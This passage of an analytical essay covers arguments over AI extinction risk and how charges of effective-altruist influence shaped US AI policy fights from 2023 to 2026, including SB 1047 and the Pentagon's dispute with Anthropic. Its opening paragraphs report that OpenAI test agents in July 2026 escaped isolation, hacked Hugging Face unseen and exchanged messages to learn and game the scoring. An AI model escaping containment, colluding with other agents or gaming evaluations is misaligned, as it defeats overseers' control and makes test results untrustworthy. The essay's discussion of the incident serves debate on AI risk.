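The most important test of earlier warnings came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. According to Insider.gr, they got out and broke into Hugging Face without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. Smartmania reports that METR and Redwood Research found the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and had attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could game it. Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

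People who warned about AI had described both parts of this behaviour long before. Swoboda and colleagues trace one part to a comparison with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. A designer who rewards an AI system for a high score is rewarding something slightly different from the work the score is meant to measure. The other part is instrumental convergence. The agents tried to reach the internet and work together because both helped them get a better score, without anyone having to give them those goals.

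The July attack supports these warnings, but the L.A. Times was right to call it only "partly" what doomers had feared. The agents pursued a petty aim and had no evident plan to gain lasting power. OpenAI eventually discovered what they had done and stopped them. The attack did not involve an intelligence explosion.

How much the attack should raise someone's estimate of extinction risk depends on whether people who dismiss that risk would also have expected it. The attack would also fit the view of a security engineer who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense but expected software rewarded for a score to look for shortcuts, and some of it to escape from a badly built test environment.

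To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI could kill everyone, and that an incident like this one was 80 percent likely by 2026 if that is true. If the incident was 40 percent likely on the engineer's view, it should raise the reader's estimate to about 18 percent. If it was 70 percent likely on her view, the estimate should rise only to about 11 percent. Either way, the reader should be more worried than before, but would still need to examine most of the argument that AI could cause extinction.

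The July attack is little evidence for the last step, that a system outside human control could kill everyone. People also disagree about whether humans could recover from worse failures. LeCun's side can point out that people recovered from this attack and that OpenAI then tightened its controls, which is consistent with people learning from each failure. Yampolskiy's side can answer that people recovered because these agents were still weak, and that the same failure in a much more capable system might leave no second chance. The incident fits both accounts, so it doesn't settle their main disagreement.

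### What 350 signatures are worth

More than 350 people signed the extinction statement of 2023 on the day it appeared. If they had each reached their conclusion separately, the number would be impressive. If many of them had relied on the same books, friends and assumptions, they could all have made the same mistake. Statisticians have a standard way to estimate how much such overlap matters:

effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

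Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same mistake. The formula gives the number of independent people whose average estimate would be as accurate as the group's, assuming that everyone is equally reliable and every pair has the same correlation. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error, a measure of its typical size, by n. When errors are correlated, averaging can't remove the part of the error that everyone shares.

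| Correlation between errors (r) | Effective number, 350 people | Effective number, 3,500 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 3,500 |
| 0.01 | 78 | 97 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 |

If the correlation between the 350 signatories' errors is 0.2, their opinions count for about as much as five independent ones. If it is 0.05, they count for about as much as 19. Expanding the list to 3,500 similar people would add almost nothing in either case. At 0.2, one equally reliable person whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add far more than the extra 3,150 signatures. This is why critics and defenders argue so much about outsiders like Hinton and Bengio. The two are probably more independent of effective altruism than most safety researchers are, but they are not very independent of each other because they worked in the same small field for decades. LeCun came from that field too and reached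 the opposite conclusion, so their shared background did not determine their conclusions.

Nobody knows r, the correlation between experts' errors, because measuring it would require comparing each person's estimate with the right answer, which is what they are arguing about. Agreement doesn't show that r is high, because people who have all understood the evidence correctly will also agree. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a complaint from AI ethics that safety researchers are mostly highly educated white men from elite universities and so share the same blind spots. If that is accurate, it is a reason to suspect a higher r. The paper also warns that the usual picture of two opposing camps is a stereotype and that people within each camp disagree, which could mean a lower r. The statement's signatories included specialists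 in pandemics and climate change, but they may have taken the AI researchers' word for the danger.

The same discount applies to everyone else in the dispute. Eleven sceptical forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.2 provide less evidence than four independent ones. Company staff share an employer, colleagues and often a financial interest, so a warning or reassurance from a thousand of them is much weaker evidence than the same statement from a thousand independent people. Smartmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he considers absurdly high. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives a similar figure. Their agreement is weaker evidence because people who work on AI safety at rival companies read the same research.

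AI models are an extreme case. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* describes an experiment in which 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' extinction question. Their typical answer, 10%, matched the median researcher's in the latest survey, and letting the models reason for longer barely changed it. Developers train these models on much of the same text, including what people have written about AI risk, so the 241 answers may amount to little more than a single opinion taken from human writing.

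## How the charges were used in policy disputes of 2023 and 2024

Legislators rarely have time to work out how independent two experts are of each other. In 2023 and 2024, some legislators and the journalists they read asked simpler questions about who paid the experts and which movement they belonged to. Some of those asking wanted to hear from other experts as well, while others wanted to stop a bill or an appointment.

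| Date | Dispute | Main objection | Money or belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Foundation-funded fellows in Congress | Hidden influence on AI law | Both |
| October and November 2023 | Agenda of the Bletchley Park summit | Too few topics and too few kinds of guest | Mostly neither |
| December 2023 | RAND's part in President Biden's executive order | Hidden influence on the order | Both |
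| December 2023 | Federal grants for AI safety research | Weak scientific methods | Neither |
| March 2024 | Paul Christiano's appointment | Loss of objectivity | Belief |
| February to September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Exaggerated danger, interested sponsors | Both |
| July 2024 | AI regulation in general (J. D. Vance) | Rules would favour the largest companies | Money |
| November 2024 | Centre for the Governance of AI (Ted Cruz) | Unregistered foreign lobbying | Neither |

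### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Each of the three senators helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, with AI legislation had one of these fellows, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Another fellow, who had come to Congress straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require AI developers to have a licence.

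The critics Bordelon cited made two charges. The first was about belief. They said the fellows belonged to a network that steered Washington towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now, which is the distraction hypothesis. The second was that the fellows had a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quoted Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complaining that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

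Stretton's description fits the fellow from OpenAI better than it fits the programme. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trains the fellows and pays them while they work for a host office, which the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows. Open Philanthropy launched the fellowship and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered critics by saying that he had run the project independently, that fellows and their hosts chose what to work on, and that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted particular policies.

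Those rules limit what a donor can ask for, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. Whatever their views, fellows who hope for a career in AI safety have a reason to stay on good terms with the field's largest funder. The Washington Examiner reports that several fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. It also counts nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

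It is easier to document the access that Horizon's fellows had than their influence. The best evidence of influence comes from Horizon's own profiles of its fellows. In one, Horizon credits a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with "supporting export controls" on advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour such controls, but so do national security hawks with no interest in the movement. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most powerful chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped.

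The network accused of taking over the Senate's AI policy had little success there if its fellows were supposed to bring about strict rules on extinction risk. In May 2024 Schumer and his three colleagues published a policy roadmap whose most concrete request was at least $32 billion a year for AI research and innovation. They mentioned long-term risks but did not propose licensing, and Blumenthal's plan never became law. Groups concerned with present harms also disliked the roadmap. The fellows may have had smaller effects that nobody has traced.

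### Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 trade unions, charities, researchers and others sent him an open letter. They called the summit a closed-door event "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks from AI systems, and said the companies building those systems wanted to shape the rules. As examples of AI's dangers, they gave losing a job because of an algorithm and being unfairly profiled by a lender.

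The signatories complained mainly about the guest list and the choice of topics. They were suspicious of the companies, but they did not call anyone a cultist or a paid doomer. Their complaint could be right even if the risk of extinction is high, because someone who represents workers fired by software knows things that a specialist in frontier models doesn't.

They were also right about the balance of the programme. Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, and only the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British government said it did not mean to play down those wider problems, but thought national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle them. That division of work is reasonable if those governments and bodies do their share. The fourth roundtable was on the programme before the letter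 appeared, so the signatories can't claim it as a concession.

Kamala Harris, then US vice president, broadened the subject more effectively in a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. She described an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman threatened with deepfake images and a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

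Harris changed the meaning of a technical term, since a wrongful imprisonment, however terrible, does not threaten humanity as a whole. But she did not use the new meaning to dismiss the old one. Earlier in the speech she had said that AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons were profound threats that demanded global action. She argued that governments should deal with both kinds of harm, whereas people who call talk of extinction a distraction usually want less of it.

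Ten American foundations announced plans the same day to give more than $200 million to work on AI's present effects. This was a clear gain for people who wanted a wider agenda, although the open letter, published two days earlier, was too recent to have prompted such a large commitment. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration that addressed both sides' concerns. It warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models and included passages on bias, privacy and human rights.

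### RAND and Biden's executive order

Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, two days before Harris spoke. In mid-December Politico reported that researchers at RAND, a think tank that has advised the US government for decades, had helped shape the order's requirements for AI companies. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy. Politico also described RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and his colleague Jeff Alstott, who had both worked in Biden's White House, as well-known effective altruists.

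This report embarrassed a journalist at VentureBeat, a technology news site. She had just published an article about protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, without mentioning how many of her sources had links to effective altruism. Her follow-up, *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, listed the links she had missed. All five researchers who wrote a RAND study on protecting weights had strong ties to the movement, and Anthropic's security chief ran a book club for "EA-aligned" security specialists.

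One of those authors, Sella Nevo, thought she should not have been surprised. He told her that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone who had spent long in the field had probably met some of them. He found Politico's tone conspiratorial because advising policymakers "is literally what we do". He also said that neither he nor his RAND centre had been directly involved in the order or known about it. Its provisions on model weights, he said, repeated promises companies had made to the White House months before his study.

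Nevo could speak only for his own small centre. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny, RAND's chief executive, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action expected the following week. A chief executive has some reason to exaggerate to his staff, but his statement is better evidence of influence than a list of friendships because it describes an effect on policy. It does not show what "informed" meant, or whether officials would have written much the same order without RAND.

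The order also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, so its contents don't suggest that concern about extinction crowded out everything else. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive".

The most serious conflict in VentureBeat's list was between two of Matheny's roles. While he ran RAND, he was also one of five trustees with the power to choose some of Anthropic's directors, until his term ended on 31 December 2023. The trustees had no financial stake in the company, but someone who helps choose a company's board should probably not advise the government on rules for that company unless everyone involved knows about both roles. Whether Matheny believed AI might destroy humanity is irrelevant to that problem, and also to whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model's weights.

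### The House committee's letter

Biden's order also led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute was to test advanced models and give grants to outside researchers. On 14 December 2023 six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about the grants. The next day the office of one of them, Rep. Valerie Foushee, published extracts in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

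The six House lawmakers wrote that findings in AI safety "are often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from revising work after experts criticise it. They also observed that researchers in the field disagreed about its scope and basic definitions. They asked NIST to award money openly, to hold safety researchers to the same standards as other recipients of federal research funds, and to brief the committee on its plans. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) likewise reports that their main worry was that grant recipients might not follow good scientific practice.

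The legislators criticised research methods, which they could check, and did not discuss motives, though "self-referential" could be a polite way of describing a captured field whose members cite one another and never hear an outsider. Foushee's release doesn't mention effective altruism or RAND; press coverage introduced both. VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* reported that the lawmakers were particularly worried about a planned partnership between NIST and RAND, and mentioned RAND's links to technology billionaires and the "controversial" effective altruism movement. Anyone who knew the letter only from such coverage could easily have taken it for an attack on effective altruists.

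The signatories' later actions also suggest that they wanted better research and did not want to close the institute. In February 2024 three of the six, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, joined other members in requesting an extra $10 million for it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024). Schumer announced in March that NIST would get up to that amount. Later that year the same committee approved a bill to establish a permanent centre for research on the reliability and safety of AI systems, according to *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Tech Policy Press).

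The Stanford Review later counted Obernolte's 2026 AI bill as part of an effective altruist campaign. A legislator secretly working for AI safety groups would probably not have signed a letter calling their research self-referential.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that employees had threatened to resign if the institute hired Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who had founded METR's parent organisation. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's "objectivity and integrity". One source also said officials had rushed the appointment through.

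VentureBeat's report relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation", who may or may not have worked at NIST. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes Ars Technica, another technology site, describing the staff opposition as rumours and the VentureBeat article as controversial. No employee seems to have objected publicly, and there seem to be no known resignations over the appointment. Some staff may well have been unhappy, but the evidence does not support calling this a "revolt".

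Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only named expert in VentureBeat's report, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for work that Biden's order had assigned to the institute, such as testing whether AI could help people make biological or nuclear weapons. He also understood why NIST's scientists, who were used to careful measurement, might be nervous about having to build tests for hypothetical risks. He thought the commerce secretary should reconsider the appointment if the agency's best scientists really did leave over it.

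Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, appointed Christiano as head of AI safety on 17 April. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* said he would design and run tests of advanced models for abilities that matter to national security. Few people could have matched his record. At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, which companies now use in most chatbots.

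Press coverage of Christiano's appointment focused on his beliefs. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him an "AI 'doomer'" who had once predicted a 50 percent chance that AI development would end in doom. That figure was conditional on AI systems reaching human level. In an April 2023 post, he put the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 percent, and the chance that most people would die in that time at 20 percent. Both numbers are alarming, but a reader who takes "doom" to mean extinction would think he considered extinction more likely than he did. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* then presented his appointment, RAND's funding and Biden's order as "a broader pattern of influence".

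A tester who believes AI is dangerous might read an ambiguous result as a warning, which is a reason to have someone with different expectations repeat the tests. Christiano had launched the project that became METR, so it also mattered whether he would have any say if the institute hired outside evaluators, but the reported objections did not include this more ordinary concern.

Raimondo's other appointments made the leadership more varied. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, was to bring in the views of civil society groups, and Mark Latonero, who had worked on human rights and AI for the United Nations, took charge of international work. This mix resembles the balance that US law requires on advisory committees, but the announcement does not show that Raimondo chose them because of the complaints about Christiano. In June 2025 her successor, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute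 as CAISI, according to NIST.

### California's SB 1047

The charges came closest to affecting a law in California. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill about AI models that could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. In its final form, it applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down while they still controlled it, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them if they broke the rules and serious harm followed.

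Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the charge of ideology in the dispute over California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. He wrote that regulation of AI research rested on an illusion of existential risk spread by a few "delusional think-tanks". This left out Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun. LeCun's employer opposed the bill, but he had dismissed extinction risk for years and would probably have said the same at a university.

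Other opponents pointed to a possible financial motive. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored the bill, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that sells AI safety tools. Gray Swan might have gained customers if the law had required more safety checks. The complaint was legitimate and easy to remedy. Hendrycks gave up his shares in July and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. But LeCun objected to Hendrycks's opinion of AI, which nobody could ask Hendrycks to give up in the same way.

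The regulatory capture charge fits SB 1047 badly, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported the bill although his company xAI would have had to comply. Yandle's method of reading the clauses also counts against the charge, since the training-cost threshold put most of the burden on the richest developers and spared almost every start-up, while an incumbent would want the opposite.

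Some of the best arguments against the bill had nothing to do with its supporters' motives. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would hurt universities and small companies that build on openly released models, because large developers would be afraid to release their models if they could be liable for what others did with them. Li had a financial interest too, since Andreessen's firm had invested in her start-up, but anyone can check her reasoning about how developers would respond to liability.

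The legislature passed the bill in August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Earlier that month he had distinguished between AI's demonstrable and hypothetical risks and said, "I can't solve for everything", which sounds like the distraction hypothesis. In his veto message, however, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill sorted models by cost and computing power rather than by whether people used them in high-risk settings, and wrote that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

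The public record doesn't show that the ideology charge defeated the bill, since Newsom accepted the danger that LeCun called an illusion. His stated reasons may not have been his real ones, though, and the industry had lobbied him hard. Newsom then asked Li and other academics to advise him on a replacement. The people who wanted to discredit any rule about catastrophic risk had delayed one and weakened it, but a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

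### Vance and Cruz

J. D. Vance made a version of the capture argument at a Senate hearing in July 2024, a few days before Donald Trump chose him as his running mate. He worried that chief executives of companies already ahead in AI kept coming to Congress to describe terrible dangers and ask for quick regulation. He said a law written under that pressure would work "to the advantage of those incumbents" and not of American consumers.

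Vance was talking about executives and money. He did not claim that the dangers were imaginary or that university scientists had invented them, and someone who wants strict rules could agree with everything he said. Most large companies were fighting SB 1047 that summer, which already showed that they do not always favour AI regulation. Vance's remarks did not directly affect any bill, but he returned to the argument as vice president.

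On 21 November 2024, after Trump won the election, Ted Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that studies AI policy. Cruz was then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. FedScoop reports that he released the letter on 2 December and that he wanted to know whether the Centre had registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That law requires people who do political work in the United States for foreign organisations to disclose it.

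The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) lists the activities Cruz cited as evidence. The Centre had co-hosted a conference in San Francisco, lobbied legislators and officials, sent comments to federal agencies, and spoken at one of the Senate's forums on AI. The law firm Wiley summarised the allegation for its clients in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024). The allegation concerned nationality and registration, so a British adviser might have to register whatever their views on AI risk, while an American would not.

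The rest of Cruz's case was political. He called European AI rules "onerous" and blamed the "radical left", according to PYMNTS's *Ted Cruz Seeks Probe into European Influence on US AI Laws* (2024). In his letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published (2024), he warned of enforceable standards that would "empower unelected bureaucrats" to oversee AI development. He also cited an AI safety agreement with Britain and a treaty with European governments as examples of foreign influence, although American officials had chosen to sign both.

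The Centre replied that it was aware of the request. No enforcement action seems to have followed. Garland left office two months later, and in February 2025 his successor, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Had the Centre registered, the public would have learned more about who paid for its work in the United States, but not whether its advice was good.

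### Broader panels and discredited rules

These disputes differ in whether the critics' remedy would still make sense if the experts were right about AI. Open competition for research grants would still make sense, because even a field that has correctly identified a danger can waste public money on poor studies. So would inviting trade unions to Bletchley Park, or telling senators who pays their advisers. Barring Christiano would not, because the government would lose one of the people best able to measure the danger. LeCun's objection to SB 1047 also depended on the experts being wrong, so he needed to show that they were, and calling their organisations delusional didn't do that.

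Critics of the first kind asked for less and had allies among people who took the danger seriously. The House committee's leaders could demand better science from the safety institute in December and more money for it in February without contradicting themselves. Harris could likewise raise both present harms and extinction. Compromise is harder with someone who says the whole subject is an illusion, although Newsom tried by accepting the concern and rejecting the bill.

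Claims of influence need the same scrutiny whichever side makes them. Politico's reports established that people with ties to effective altruism had jobs close to the people writing AI policy, and Matheny's remark shows that RAND contributed something to at least one order. Nobody has published drafts or messages showing which clauses changed because of these people or RAND. There is just as little evidence that the critics' charges changed the outcomes. Raimondo hired Christiano despite the charges, and neither she nor Newsom cited an expert's ideology as a reason for a decision.

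## How the Trump administration used the charge against regulation and Anthropic

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, people who had criticised AI safety experts while working in the Senate or at venture capital firms began to run the government's AI policy. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. On 11 February Vance, now vice president, told an international summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He repeated his 2024 argument that officials should be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

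Vance's argument was about companies and their interests. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, directed it first at Anthropic and then at effective altruism.

### Sacks's two claims

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of increasingly powerful AI. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

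Yandle's method of reading a law's clauses can partly test this claim about money. Anthropic had supported SB 53, the California law that Newsom signed that September. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they apply to Anthropic but not to start-ups. Sacks could answer that Anthropic already published safety plans, and that a law requiring them would cost it less than a rival that didn't. But any such advantage would be only over other very large companies. Sacks also attributed much of the states' activity to one company, though legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025, on many different subjects.

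In November he claimed more broadly that the public's distrust of AI was not organic. Roytburg reports that he blamed "propaganda money" from the donors on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map and called the groups they funded the "Doomer Industrial Complex". As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential and also posed unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum".

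Sacks's figures match an Ipsos survey that Stanford University's AI Index published in 2025, but the rest of that survey is evidence against his claim that the donors caused the gap with China. If they had, Americans should be more distrustful of AI than people in similar countries where the donors spent much less. The share who saw more benefit than harm was 39 percent in the United States, 40 percent in Canada and 36 percent in the Netherlands. Americans should also have grown more distrustful as the money arrived, but the share who saw more benefit than harm rose from 35 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2024, a period that included both open letters and most of the early publicity about extinction.

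The money may still have had an effect. Canadians and the Dutch read American news, and American opinion might have improved faster without the warnings. But comparing the United States with China can't show what the donors achieved, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise a technology their government promotes.

People's reasons for distrusting AI also fit the theory badly. The donors on the map are best known for funding work on catastrophic risks, but Matthew Adelstein argues that most people have more immediate worries. His point fits the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, as well as David Shor's later polling, in which more voters expected widespread job losses than a threat to humanity. A campaign to spread fear of "Godlike" AI would be unlikely to make people worry about their jobs.

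### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The charge first had practical consequences in a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, officials asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

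Dario Amodei gave his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to carry out lethal attacks by itself, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Neither reason depends on concerns about extinction or future generations. The company also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", so conviction played a part, but many people who have never heard of effective altruism also object to mass surveillance.

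On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic "Radical Left" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth wrote that Anthropic had "cloaked" itself in "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to force the military into submission. He told the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even outside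 defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Anthropic's leaders reject the label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*). The company's early staff and funders did have strong ties to the movement, so the connection Hegseth drew was real. But those ties have no bearing on whether Claude can be trusted to choose targets, which the department could have tested.

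Michael had a better argument. He said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the department call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A commander mid-operation can't reasonably wait for a company to answer the phone. Many people would also agree with Hegseth that elected leaders, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the armed forces fight. Both points are good reasons for the department to buy a different AI model, but not for making the housing finance regulator stop using Claude too. Lin agreed that the department was free to switch, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change.

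### Two courts, two explanations

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, writing that they "appear designed to punish Anthropic". Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including its claim that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech.

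The government's case for the designation rested on a four-page memorandum in which Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a model after delivering it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The department's behaviour also made its fear hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

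Lin quoted Hegseth's remarks about effective altruism and "Silicon Valley ideology" as evidence of his motive. The remarks helped Anthropic in court because they made it easier to argue that he had punished the company for its beliefs.

It did not help in the second case, which concerned the department's additional designation of Anthropic under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to such orders go to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

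| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No, though the dissenting judge thought so |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Wider ban and first designation unlawful | Department may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

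Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court distinguished Lin's reading of the first law without rejecting it. The majority concluded that Claude might fail the military even if its makers meant no harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and a claim that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin had found similar evidence weak. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, Anthropic had fixed the problem, and Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to the operation.

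The courts' disagreement about motive is harder to resolve. Amodei refused the contract term and criticised the department publicly at about the same time, so each court had to judge what officials would have done if he had refused quietly. Lin thought they would have responded much more mildly, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court found "no causal connection" between the company's speech and the designation. Neither court had to decide whether effective altruism had shaped Anthropic's position.

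### September 2026

Officials turned the phrase into a slogan six months after Hegseth's post. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September. According to Singer's summary, he claimed that the company's researchers believed AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He described AI's enormous benefits as well as its dangers, and proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Other AI executives soon backed him.

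Trump responded on 14 September, the day Shyam Sankar published his essay against effective altruism. "The robots will not be taking over," he told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, adding, "The whole thing is a hoax." On social media he compared fear of AI to the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia and to his impeachments, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026).

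By the next day the Department of War had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Singer says the words were printed over a picture of Trump saluting, and that he first took them for satire. The post came from the account of the department's chief technology officer. Michael, who holds that position and wrote the March memorandum against Anthropic, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

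The following week Amodei and Altman told the United Nations Security Council that no country or company could manage AI's risks alone, Yáñez-Richards reports. That same week a memo about effective altruism began to circulate inside the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained a copy, report that a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House wrote it with Trump as its intended reader. The Khaleej Times and other outlets that carried AFP's report call it a "White House memo". The memo is better evidence of what people around the president wanted him to think than of official policy.

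The memo's full text does not seem to be public, and it is known mainly from the passages Curi and Caputo quote. Its author wrote that effective altruism puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The author also claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline", named Amodei among the people who built its network, and described his family's connections as "The Anthropic knot". In Curi and Caputo's article, the word "globalist" comes from an unnamed source close to the administration, though some reports attribute it to the memo.

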